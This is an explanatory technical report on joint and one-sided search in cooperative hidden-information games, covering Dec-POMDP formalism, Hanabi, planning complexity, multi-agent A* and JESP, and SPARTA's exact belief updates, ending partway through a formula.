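# Joint search and one-sided search in cooperative games with hidden information: how they work and what they cost

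## What is a cooperative game with hidden information, and what does it mean to search in one?

In a cooperative game with hidden information, several players share one score and each sees only part of the situation. Because they share a score, no player gains by deceiving another. Coordination is difficult because each player must act without knowing everything the others know, and usually can't freely ask. Some problems outside games have the same structure. In *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) list Mars rovers that choose which sites to sample, sensor networks used for surveillance, and job queues that must accept work or pass it on while seeing only their own length and their neighbours'.

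Searching in such a game means using computation during play to look for a better move than the one given by a prepared plan. Most measurements of how much this helps come from one card game, Hanabi.

### The formal model

Researchers usually describe these games as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. In the definition that Oliehoek and colleagues give, a Dec-POMDP consists of:

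- a number of players, *n*;
- a set of states, each a complete description of the situation, including the parts that no player can see;
- a set of actions for each player, where one action from every player together makes up a joint action;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action;
- a set of observations for each player, and an observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations once a joint action has led to a new state;
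- one reward function *R*(*s*, *a*), shared by the whole team, which depends on the state *s* and the joint action *a*;
- a horizon *h*, the number of time steps, and a probability distribution over starting states.

The word "Markov" refers to the transitions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and joint action.

The players never see the state. At time *t*, player *i* has only its action-observation history, the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far (*o*⁰, *a*⁰, *o*¹, …, *o*ᵗ). A policy for player *i* assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history the player might have. A joint policy consists of one policy for each player, and its value is the team's expected total reward from following it: *V*(π) = E[*R*(*s*⁰, *a*⁰) + … + *R*(*s*ʰ⁻¹, *a*ʰ⁻¹)]. The team may work out its joint policy together before the game starts, but during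 play each player must follow its own policy using only its own history.

This separation makes team problems much harder than single-player ones. A single player in a partly hidden world can condense its history into a probability distribution over states and update that distribution after each observation. The equivalent calculation for a team requires everyone's actions and observations, and no player has all of these during play. Finding the best joint policy is provably intractable in general.

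### The rules of Hanabi

Hanabi is a game for two to five players, and this report focuses mainly on the two-player version. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5, so there are 25 different card types. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards facing outward, so only the partner can see them.

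On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. At least one card has to match, and the hint uses up one of eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card, which wins back a token. The rules forbid this when the team already has all eight.
- Play a card. If it is the next one its stack needs, it goes on the stack. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

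After a discard or a play, the player draws a replacement. A player has at most 20 moves to choose from: five cards to play, five cards to discard, five colours to name and five ranks to name. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has had one last turn after the deck runs out. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, or zero if it has lost all three lives.

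*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) counts at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the tokens at the start, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. That is too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team wants to play, so good players have to get more information from each move than its literal content.

In Dec-POMDP terms, a state of two-player Hanabi consists of the order of the deck, both hands, the stacks, the discards and the tokens. A player takes an empty action on the other player's turn, which is why Fan and Farina (2026), in *Field-Time Transformers*, count 21 actions where the rules allow 20. Both players see every move in Hanabi, whereas players in a general Dec-POMDP see only their own actions.

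### What a partner's move reveals

A belief is a probability distribution over what a player cannot see, given its history and the policy it assumes the others follow. In Hanabi, it is a distribution over the player's own hand. Part of it comes from counting cards, as in an example from *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026). Hints have narrowed one card in a player's hand to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. After subtracting the copies visible elsewhere, the player has eight candidates left. Three of them are playable (one red 2 and two blue 4s), so the play has a 3/8 chance of succeeding.

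This count ignores the partner's reasons for hinting. Call the player Bob and the partner Alice, who can see the card, and suppose she would give the latest hint 90% of the time if the card were playable and 30% of the time if it were not. Bob should then weight each playable candidate by 0.9 and each of the others by 0.3, which raises his chance of success to 2.7/4.2, or about 64%. He could be certain that the card is playable if Alice gave such hints only for playable cards, and his chance would stay at 37.5% if she hinted without regard to playability. What he can conclude from the hint therefore depends on the policy he attributes to her. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of a hand is proportional to its old probability times the probability that the partner, following the assumed policy, would have made the observed move if that were the hand.

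Experienced players can infer a lot from a single hint. In an example from Bard and colleagues, a player who could point out a teammate's 1s instead names the colour red, which picks out a single card. The teammate concludes that the red card is playable, since there was little other reason to mention it, and may also conclude that another card in the hand is a 1 that cannot be played, because the player avoided naming the rank.

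Fukushima and colleagues tested whether people communicate in this way. They took 425 two-player games from hanab.live, a public website, and calculated how likely each of 9,017 plays was to fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The players failed 26.2 percentage points less often than those calculations predicted. The study also proved that this gap would shrink to zero over many games if partners' choices conveyed nothing beyond their literal content, provided the shuffle is fair and players use only what the game shows them. The size of the gap does not measure how much extra information passed between partners. Players on this site can use a published set of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap.

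Such conventions can be arbitrary. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel et al., 2025) gives the example of one team that uses blue to signal "play" and another that uses red. Each team does well by itself, but players from different teams will misread each other's signals when paired. The accuracy of a player's belief therefore depends on how well it knows its partner's policy.

### Common knowledge

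A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In Hanabi, the stacks, the discards, the tokens and every past move and hint are common knowledge. Neither player's hand is common knowledge, because its owner cannot see it.

Private and common knowledge differ as soon as the cards are dealt. Before the first move, the chance that Alice's leftmost card is a red 1 is 3 in 50, based on public information. But Alice can see Bob's hand. If two of his five cards are red 1s, only one is left among the 45 cards she cannot see, so her own estimate falls to 1 in 45. Bob cannot tell that it has fallen, because he cannot see his own cards. To predict what she will do, he has to consider every hand he might be holding and what she would believe in each case.

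For this reason some methods work with the public belief state, which is the probability distribution over all the players' private histories given only what is common knowledge. A player's range is the set of private histories they could have, judging from public information alone. In two-player Hanabi, a range amounts to a list of possible hands. With five cards in a hand and 25 card types, there are at most 25⁵ = 9,765,625 hands, and somewhat fewer in practice because each card has a limited number of copies. A computer can store this list and update it after every move, which is not possible in every game. Stratego, a board game with concealed pieces, has more than 10³³ possible configurations according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), too many to enumerate.

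### Why Hanabi became the standard test

Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a benchmark in 2019, when game-playing AI was best known for its success in competitive games such as chess, Go and poker. In a two-player game with opposed interests, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent. It gives no such guarantee in a cooperative game, because the value of one player's policy depends on what its teammates do. Hanabi combines this problem with hidden cards and a tight limit on communication, and its rules fit on a page. Bard and colleagues also released a free simulator that takes about a tenth of a millisecond per turn.

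In the two-player game, two general-purpose learning programs of the time averaged 20.64 and 22.73 points, the second after 20 billion steps of practice. Both scored below a program built from hand-written rules, which averaged 22.99. Only a learning method that explicitly tracked public beliefs beat the hand-written program, averaging 23.92.

Hanabi has remained a standard test. Sokota and colleagues call it "the premier benchmark for cooperative imperfect-information games", and researchers now test language models on it too. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models that were current in 2025. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, under a lenient rule that lets a team keep its points after losing all its lives.

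Specialised programs score close to the maximum. In the two-player game, Fan and Farina's network, published in November 2026, averages 24.78 points and plays 84.7% of its games perfectly. The program of Sokota and colleagues, with both players searching, averages 24.65 and plays 77.5% perfectly. The difference of 0.13 points is more than a third of the gap between the searching program's average and a perfect score, and it corresponds to about seven more perfect games in every hundred. Near the maximum, a gain of a few hundredths of a point can therefore be a real improvement.

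A small difference in average score also takes many games to detect. Sokota and colleagues played 10,000 games per condition and had a standard error of 0.007 to 0.008 points on their two-player averages. At that sample size, two programs have to differ by about 0.02 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* that some shuffles make 25 points impossible and that nobody knows the highest average a team could reach, so it is unclear how much current scores can still improve.

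### Two ways to search

Before play, the players agree on a joint policy, called the blueprint, which is common knowledge among them. It can be a set of hand-written rules or a neural network trained by playing with copies of itself. A blueprint has to prescribe a move for every situation that could arise. According to Facebook AI (2019), the laboratory where Lerer and colleagues worked, search is useful because even the best trained blueprints only roughly approximate the best play in any particular situation and sometimes choose clearly inferior moves. A player who searches concentrates on the current situation.

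The usual tool is the rollout, a simulated continuation of the game. Alice draws a possible hand for herself from her belief, tries a candidate move, and simulates the rest of the game with both players following the blueprint. She repeats this with other hands and other moves, then picks the move with the highest average score. Sokota and colleagues use 10,000 rollouts per decision, or 500 per move when all 20 moves are legal. The averages depend on Alice's belief, so if she is wrong about which cards she probably holds, more rollouts will not correct the error.

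In one-sided search, which most papers call single-agent search, only Alice does this and Bob keeps to the blueprint. When Bob moves, Alice checks what the blueprint prescribes for him given each hand she might be holding, and rules out every hand for which it prescribes a different move. Her belief stays accurate with modest computation because she can treat Bob as a known part of the environment. The drawback is that Bob's own moves don't improve.

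Joint search, or multi-agent search, improves both players' moves. Bob can then no longer use the blueprint to interpret Alice's move, because she may have departed from it. He has to rerun her search for each hand he might hold to find out what she would have chosen. After Bob moves, Alice has to rerun his search in the same way, and for that she also needs to know what he believed when he chose his move. Facebook AI gives the example of a red 5. If Bob thinks he probably holds one, that affects his choice, so Alice has to account for his belief even though she can see that he does not hold one. Both players therefore have to compute what they would do in situations that at least one of them knows are not real.

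Doing this over a range of nearly 10 million hands is impractical, so Lerer and colleagues have the players rerun each other's searches only when the range is small enough. Even then, joint search can take hundreds of times as many rollouts as one-sided search. The players could avoid this extra computation by each running one-sided search at the same time, which is called independent search. But each would then be interpreting the other's moves using a policy the other no longer followed.

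The question is how many points joint search adds to the gains from one-sided search, and whether beliefs that take less computation, either exact or learned by a neural network, could add the same points. Fan and Farina's network outscores the published search programs with a single pass through the network per move, so anyone deciding how to use computing power on Hanabi must now weigh search during play against training a better blueprint beforehand.

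## How much harder is it to plan for a team than for one player?

Finding the best joint policy for a team is intractable in general, and so is finding the best policy for a single player who sees only part of the situation. A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how a team makes planning harder.

The two-agent tiger problem comes from *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, by Nair, Tambe and colleagues (2003). Two players face two doors, with a tiger behind one and riches behind the other. At each step, both players choose whether to listen or open a door, and they cannot talk to each other. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, independently of the other. Once anyone opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door and the game continues. The team loses 2 points when both listen. It gains 20 when both open the door to the riches, loses 50 when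 both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 when they open different doors. If one player opens a door while the other listens, the team gains 9 for the riches or loses 101 for the tiger.

### Counting the plans

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each history. Some deterministic joint policy is always at least as good as any randomised one, so the team can ignore randomised policies. Under a deterministic policy, a player's past observations determine its past actions, so the sequence of observations is enough to identify the history.

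With |*O*| possible observations there are |*O*|ᵗ sequences of length *t*. A game of *h* steps calls for an action after 0, 1, …, *h* − 1 observations, so a policy must fix *N* actions, where

*N* = 1 + |*O*| + … + |*O*|ʰ⁻¹ = (|*O*|ʰ − 1) / (|*O*| − 1).

With |*A*| actions to choose from each time, one player has |*A*|ᴺ policies. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, which gives these numbers:

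| Horizon | Actions to fix (*N*) | Policies for one player | Pairs of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 4 × 10²⁹ |

The number of possible policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. This is already true for one player, and adding a partner only squares the number. The larger difference is that a single player can plan without enumerating every policy.

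A single player in the tiger problem can summarize everything it has heard as one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. After two sounds from the left, that probability is 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 97%. Nothing else about the past affects what happens next, so the player can work backwards from the last step to find the best action for each value of this probability, without listing whole policies.

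In a team, what the partner has heard also matters, because it determines what the partner will do. In the three-step game, one plan is for both players to listen twice, then for each to open a door only if both sounds they heard pointed the same way. Each player hears the tiger on the correct side twice with probability 0.7225, on the wrong side twice with probability 0.0225, and once on each side with probability 0.255. The last step's reward, averaged over all combinations of what the two players heard, is 9.19 points. Listening twice subtracts 4 points, so the plan is worth 5.19. This equals the optimum that Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2012) computed in *MAA∗*, first presented in 2005.

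If the players could pool their four sounds before the last step and open a door whenever at least three agreed, the same two rounds of listening would lead to a value of 13.02. Without pooling, a player who has heard the tiger on the left twice is 97% sure where it is, but does not know whether the partner will open the same door, open the other one or keep listening.

### What the complexity results establish

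Complexity theory makes the difference precise by classifying how hard it is to decide whether some policy earns at least a given expected total in a game with fewer steps than states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that this problem is PSPACE-complete for one player. This means that a computer can solve it using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and that no other problem solvable within such a memory limit is harder.

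For two or more players, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, that the question is NEXP-complete. NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of questions for which a computer can check a correct guess in exponential time. Here the guess is a joint policy, which can take exponential time to write down.

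Theorists have proved that some problems in NEXP have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the team problem, which is NEXP-complete, cannot have one. The one-player problem is widely conjectured to have none either, but this is unproven. Known exact algorithms for one player take exponential time in the worst case, while an exact algorithm for teams will most likely need doubly exponential time.

The proof by Bernstein and colleagues shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two players. The puzzle is to decide whether given types of square tile can fill an *n* × *n* grid, subject to rules about which may sit side by side or one above the other. In the game, the environment picks two positions in the grid at random and reveals one to each player, and each player names a tile. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to one valid tiling, for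 example because the positions are adjacent and the tiles do not match. Each player's policy must name a tile for every position, so it amounts to a complete tiling. The players can be sure of losing nothing only if both use the same valid tiling.

A single player who saw both positions would only have to find two tiles that fit each other. The two players need a plan that works for every pair of positions, because neither knows what the other has seen. Dealing out the positions takes only about 4 log₂ *n* steps, so a short game can encode a very large grid.

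Finding a joint policy within a fixed margin of the best is also NEXP-hard in the worst case, according to Koops in *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs*. Some restricted problems are easier. For teams whose members affect and observe separate parts of the world, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found complexity classes ranging from NEXP down to P (solvable in polynomial time).

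*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state. It also points out that if communication makes every observation public, the team's problem becomes a one-player problem again. Weaker communication does not have this effect in general. In every class that Goldman and Zilberstein considered, adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged.

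### One planner for the whole team

A team can recover a common belief state without communicating, at a price. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis describe how in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). Their common-information method imagines a coordinator who knows only what all the players know in common. At each step:

1. The coordinator holds the public belief state, extended here to cover the state of the world as well as the private histories.
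2. It cannot choose an action for Alice, because it does not know her private history. It chooses a prescription instead, which is a function that assigns an action to every private history she might have. It chooses one for Bob too.
3. Each player looks up its real private history in its prescription and takes the action listed there.
4. Some new information becomes common, such as the move a player made. The coordinator knows the prescriptions, so it can use Bayes' theorem to work out which private histories are now more or less likely.

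Nobody has to act as the coordinator during play, because every player knows the common information and can compute the same prescriptions from it. The coordinator is a single decision-maker with a belief about a hidden state, so its problem is an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the standard one-player methods apply.

The method also accounts for signalling. If a prescription assigns different moves to different private histories, Alice's move reveals something about what she has seen. The coordinator counts the value of that information when it compares prescriptions, so it can discover a convention by optimising. A planner who chose Alice's action only for her actual situation would miss this, because her action is informative only if she would have acted differently had she seen something else.

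The drawback of the common-information method is the number of possible prescriptions. In the tiger problem, each player has four private histories at the third step, so there are 3⁴ = 81 prescriptions for each player and 6,561 pairs. At the fourth step there are 43 million pairs. In two-player Hanabi, Alice's private information is Bob's hand. A prescription for her assigns a move to each of the nearly 10 million hands he might hold, so the number of possible prescriptions has as many as 12.7 million digits. The method therefore works best when the players have little private information at any one time, however long the game is.

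In the tiger problem the players share no observations, and only the plan itself is common knowledge. The public belief state then becomes what Dibangoye and colleagues call an occupancy state, the probability of each combination of state *x* and joint history *o* given the plan so far. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, write its update as

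*s*ₜ₊₁(*y*, (*o*, *u*, *z*)) = Σₓ *s*ₜ(*x*, *o*) · P(*y*, *z* | *x*, *u*), with *u* = *a*ₜ(*o*).

Here *a*ₜ is the planner's choice of mapping from each player's private history to its action, *z* is the new joint observation, and *y* is the next state. The update is deterministic and the planner learns nothing during play, so it can work out the whole sequence of occupancy states in advance and apply dynamic programming to them.

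If both players keep listening in the tiger problem, the occupancy state has 2 × 4ᵗ entries after *t* steps, which is 128 after three steps and more than two million after ten. Practical solvers therefore merge histories. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) explains that the solver of Dibangoye and colleagues groups similar histories and keeps only a limited window of the past. With these shortcuts, the solver runs faster on highly structured problems, but it still takes exponential time and can miss the best policy when older observations matter.

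Peralez and colleagues reduced the computation in each planning step by having the planner choose one player's mapping at a time, with later choices taking earlier ones into account. They proved that this preserves the optimum, since maximising over a pair of mappings is the same as maximising over one and then the other. Given a linear estimate of future value, the planner can also pick the best action for each private history separately, without listing whole mappings. The time for one step then grows polynomially with the size of the occupancy state, whereas the older method was doubly exponential in the worst case. However, the occupancy state keeps growing, and the planning horizon is multiplied by the number of players.

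The Bayesian Action Decoder, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2019, was an early attempt to apply the coordinator's view to a large game. It is the belief-tracking method that beat the hand-written program in Bard and colleagues' comparison. A neural network takes an approximate public belief as input and outputs a move for each possible private hand, and the acting player makes the move given for the hand it sees. To keep the belief manageable, the method stores a separate distribution for each card, which loses information about how the cards depend on each other. Later Hanabi programs use public beliefs for search during play.

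### Searching through joint plans

Another approach searches directly through joint policies and tries to discard most of them unseen. Szer and colleagues did this with multi-agent A∗, which extends a classic search algorithm to teams. Each node in its search tree is a joint plan for the first *t* steps, with a score

*F* = (value of the first *t* steps) + (optimistic estimate of the rest).

The algorithm repeatedly extends the plan with the highest score. The estimate must never be too low. One way to ensure this is to assume that the players will see the true state from step *t* onwards, which can only help them. Once the algorithm has a complete plan whose value is at least as high as every remaining score, that plan is optimal.

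At horizon 4, the algorithm solved the tiger problem after evaluating 944,512,102 pairs of policies, about one in every 218,000 possible pairs. These runs took up to several hours on a 3.4-gigahertz computer. Extending a plan by one step still meant considering (|*A*|^(|*O*|ᵗ))ⁿ continuations for *n* players, the same as the number of joint prescriptions available to the coordinator.

Koops and colleagues avoided this explosion in 2023 by extending a plan one action at a time. Each step fixes one player's action after one history, so a node has only as many children as the player has actions. The tree becomes exponentially deep instead of doubly exponentially wide, and a good estimate can rule out a bad plan after a few decisions. At the fourth step of the tiger problem, a path through the tree contains 16 such decisions with three options each, whereas a node in the older algorithm's tree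 has 43 million children. The solver also merges histories that give a player the same beliefs about the state and the partner. For example, hearing left then right is as informative as hearing right then left.

With a limit of 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory, this extended the longest horizon anyone had solved exactly from 6 to 12 in the tiger problem, according to Koops. The longest horizon rose from 4 to 9 in a problem with two Mars rovers and from 4 to 5 in one where two robots push boxes.

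Longer horizons require giving up the guarantee of an optimal policy. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗*, let each player remember only its last few observations and abandoned unpromising plans early. They also calculated upper bounds on the best possible value by pretending that the players learn the true state every few steps. Peralez and colleagues ran their planner on the same problems with a limit of one hour on one processor core. At horizon 100 the two approaches compare as follows:

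| Problem | One player's mapping at a time (up to 1 hour) | Pruned A∗ search (up to 10 minutes per setting) | Best known upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 170.91 | 170.9 | 206.4 |
| Box pushing | 2,366.21 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 |
| Mars rovers | 255.18 | 234.1 | 265.7 |

In box pushing, the better plan reaches 99% of the upper bound. In the tiger problem the gap is 17%, but most of it may come from a loose bound. Neither method is better throughout, and the time limits differ. Still, the results show that planners can find near-optimal plans for 100 steps in some small problems that they can solve exactly for only a handful of steps. Peralez and colleagues also handled larger teams. For seven robots collecting cans over ten steps, their planner found a plan worth 185.5 points within the hour, while the version that chose all seven mappings at once ran out of time even at two steps.

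More recent exact work covers teams that can communicate some of the time. In *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) model players whose ability to share what they have seen depends on chance, the state and their actions. They proved that the problem remains NEXP-complete and adapted the small-step search to solve it exactly. The table below gives their results for the tiger problem at horizon 10, where the middle row allows sharing some of the time:

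| Communication | Best value | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.18 | 271 seconds |
| Intermittent | 34.72 | under 1 second |
| Always | 60.51 | under 1 second |

Without communication, the same solver had needed 1 second at horizon 8 and 6 seconds at horizon 9, so the jump to 271 seconds shows how abruptly exact methods can reach their limit. However, allowing some communication can make planning slower. In one version of the Mars problem at horizon 6, where the rovers could share information only at certain sites, the solver took 143 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for rovers that never communicated, and found a plan of exactly the same value.

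### Fixing the partner's policy

Planning becomes much easier if only one player's policy can change. If Bob's policy is fixed and Alice knows it, as in one-sided search, she faces a POMDP. Its hidden state has to include Bob's history as well as the state of the world, because his next action depends on that history. Nair and colleagues write her belief as a distribution *b*ₜ over pairs (*s*, *h*) of a state and a history of Bob's. After she takes action *a* and observes *o*, she updates it:

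*b*ₜ₊₁(*s*′, (*h*, *o*_B)) ∝ Σₛ *b*ₜ(*s*, *h*) · P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, π_B(*h*)) · P(*o*, *o*_B | *s*′, *a*, π_B(*h*)).

Here π_B(*h*) is the action Bob's policy prescribes after history *h*, and *o*_B is his next observation. Alice's best policy in this POMDP is her best response to Bob.

Whether this is practical depends on the size of the hidden state. In the tiger problem, Bob's history can take 2ᵗ values after *t* observations, so Alice's belief doubles in size at every step. Her belief stays small if Bob's policy needs little memory. A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed number of internal nodes, each with an assigned action, and each observation moves the player to another node. Alice then tracks Bob's current node instead of his full history, however long the game lasts.

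Hanabi reduces the computation in a different way. Every move is public, so Alice's hand is the only thing Bob sees that she does not. Her belief about what he has seen is therefore just a belief about her own cards, which is why one-sided search can compute it exactly.

Nair and colleagues used best responses to plan for the whole team. JESP (Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies) starts from an arbitrary joint policy, replaces one player's policy with its best response to the others, then moves on to the next player. The team's value never falls, and the process stops when no player can improve it alone. On a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4, JESP took 318 seconds at horizon 3 when it found each best response by trying every policy. With dynamic programming over beliefs, that time was too short to measure, and horizon 7, where each player has about 4 × 10⁶⁰ policies, took 30 seconds.

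JESP can stop at a poor policy, as the tiger problem shows. In a variant that Nair and colleagues tested, the team earns 20 points if both players open the right-hand door and the tiger isn't there, and 0 if it is. The two outcomes are equally likely, so opening that door together at both steps of a two-step game is worth 20 points on average. Suppose both players start with a policy of always listening, which is worth −4. If Alice alone opens a door at the first step, the expected reward is (9 − 101)/2 = −46. If she listens first and then opens the door that seems safe, the expected reward at the second step is 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5, which is still worse than the −2 from listening. Bob is in the same position, so neither player changes and JESP stops at −4.

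The team can reach 20 points only through a joint deviation, a change that helps only if both players make it. In Nair and colleagues' tests on this variant, JESP sometimes stopped at an inferior policy that neither player could improve alone, although restarting it from other random policies found the best one. Restarting does not guarantee finding the best policy, and a larger game has many more of these inferior policies.

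Despite this weakness, alternating best responses remains useful for problems too large for exact planning. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) considers games in which chance affects only the starting state. After that, the current state and the joint action fully determine the next state and the observations. The paper proves that if the partners follow finite-state controllers, finding a player's best response is a one-player problem that is also deterministic after the start. The player can then rule out possible states as it observes more, and the number it must consider never grows.

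You et al. built test problems with up to millions of states and thousands of observations per player. Occupancy states remain impractical for such problems, because uncertainty about the starting state still leads to a vast number of joint histories. Hanabi fits their definition if the state includes the deck order, since nothing is random after the shuffle, but there are about 10⁵⁶ distinguishable orders.

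### When the one-player problem is tractable

With a fixed partner, Alice still has to solve a POMDP, which is PSPACE-complete in general. In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) identified a simple condition under which approximate planning takes much less computation. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the current observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. In the tiger problem, a player who always listens can guess that the tiger is where the sound came from, which gives ρ = 0.85.

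If the player knew that its guess had been right at some recent step, it could start from that state and forget everything earlier. It does not know which guesses were right, but over a long enough run of steps at least one almost certainly was. With ρ = 0.85, the chance that three guesses in a row are all wrong is 0.15³, or about 0.3%. To keep the chance that every guess was wrong below δ, the player needs to look back about log(1/δ)/ρ steps. It therefore remembers its recent actions, observations and guesses, and a probability distribution over when its last correct guess occurred. This summary takes few enough values for dynamic programming.

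To come within ε of the best possible reward, the algorithm needs time at most polynomial in the size of the problem multiplied by

(*C*₁ · *AOSH*/ε)^(*C*₂ · log(*C*₃*H*/ε)/ρ),

where *A*, *O*, *S* and *H* are the numbers of actions, observations, states and steps, and the *C*s are constants. If ρ is fixed, the exponent grows only logarithmically with the horizon, so the time is quasipolynomial: somewhat more than polynomial but far less than exponential. A polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to exist even under this condition, because an earlier lower bound by Golowich and colleagues applies here too. It rests on the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. A linear programme can find the largest valid ρ for a given problem in polynomial time, so a planner can check in advance whether the guarantee is useful.

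The condition is hard to meet when the hidden state includes a partner's history. For each observation, the probabilities of the different guesses add up to 1, so the success rates summed over all the states cannot exceed the number of observations, and ρ is at most *O*/*S*. In the tiger problem with a fixed partner who remembers everything, the hidden state has 2 × 2ᵗ values after *t* observations and Alice hears one of two sounds, so ρ is at most 1/2ᵗ. The exponent is divided by ρ, so the guarantee soon becomes useless. If the partner follows a controller with *M* nodes, the upper bound on ρ is *O*/(*S* × *M*), which does not shrink as the game goes on.

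In Hanabi, a partner has at most 20 possible first moves, while the player's hand could be any of several million. Whatever rule the player uses to guess the hand from that move, for some hands the chance of guessing right is at most a few in a million, so the theorem is of no practical use here. One-sided search in Hanabi avoids the full one-player problem because it chooses only the current move.

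## How does one player search using exact beliefs about a partner?

Lerer and colleagues named their search method SPARTA (Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents). In its one-sided version, the team agrees before play on which player will search. If Alice searches, Bob always follows the blueprint, which is deterministic and so gives exactly one move for each history.

### Updating the belief

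Let *b*(*h*) be the probability that Alice gives to holding hand *h*. Bob makes a move *a*, and Alice then observes a result *o*, such as the cards that a hint points out or the card that Bob draws after a discard. Her new belief is

*b*′(*h*) = *b*(*h*) · π_B(*a* | *h*) · P(*o* | *h*, *a*) / *C*.

Here π_B(*a* | *h*) is the probability that Bob's policy chooses *a* when Alice holds *h*, and P(*o* | *h*, *a*) is the probability of the result *o* under the game's rules. *C* is the sum of the same product over all hands, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Lerer and colleagues write the update for complete game histories, but in Hanabi a belief about Alice's hand is enough.

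Since the blueprint is deterministic, π_B(*a* | *h*) is 1 if the blueprint prescribes Bob's actual move for hand *h* and 0 otherwise. This step therefore removes the hands for which it is 0 from Alice's list and doesn't change the relative odds of the rest.

The second factor covers the literal content of hints and the counting of cards. If Bob hints that Alice's first card is red, that rules out every hand whose first card is another colour. If he draws the only red 5, that rules out every hand containing a red 5. Drawing a card that has several copies lowers the odds that Alice holds one but doesn't rule it out. Suppose Bob draws a red 1 from a deck of 40 cards, and no other red 1 is in view. The chance of that draw was 3 in 40 if Alice holds no red 1 and 2 in 40 if she holds one, so the odds that she holds one fall by a third.

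In a small example, Alice's hand is X, Y or Z with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under the blueprint, Bob gives a certain hint if he sees X or Z and discards if he sees Y. Bob gives the hint, which is literally true of both X and Z.

| Alice's hand | Belief before | Blueprint's move for Bob | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | Hint | 0.5/0.7 = 5/7 |
| Y | 0.3 | Discard | 0 |
| Z | 0.2 | Hint | 0.2/0.7 = 2/7 |

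Alice now has to choose between playing a card and discarding one. Suppose playing scores the team 1 point more than discarding if her hand is X and 2 points fewer if her hand is Z. On average, playing then scores 5/7 × 1 − 2/7 × 2 = 1/7 of a point more than discarding, so she plays.

### Comparing the moves

In a real game Alice does not know what each move is worth with each hand, so she estimates it with rollouts. She tries every legal move on each hand she draws from her belief, so that a lucky draw raises all the scores together. With enough repetitions, the average score for move *a* approaches

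*Q*(*a*) = Σₕ *b*(*h*) · *Q*(*h*, *a*),

where *Q*(*h*, *a*) is the expected final score if Alice holds *h* and makes move *a*, and both players then follow the blueprint.

The rollouts also account for how Bob will interpret Alice's move. He responds to every move as if the blueprint had chosen it, so when she departs from the blueprint he may draw a wrong conclusion about his own cards. Alice knows his policy, so she can simulate his response, including the mistake. A move that would mislead him into a bad play gets a low average score, and she will probably reject it.

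Estimates from a few rollouts can be badly off. In the example, each simulated play is either 1 point better or 2 points worse than a discard. The true advantage of playing is 0.14 points, but after 100 rollouts there is about a one in four chance that the estimate is 0.05 points or less. After 500 rollouts the chance is about 6%.

SPARTA reduces the number of rollouts by pruning weak moves. It gives each move at least 100 rollouts, then stops simulating any move whose average is more than two standard errors below the best one. In the example, two standard errors after 100 rollouts come to about 0.27 points, so SPARTA would usually keep simulating both moves. At this stage it would usually prune a move that throws away a vital card.

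SPARTA also sets a threshold for leaving the blueprint. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) states the rule compactly: Alice plays the move with the highest estimate if

maxₐ *Q*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*_BP) > ε,

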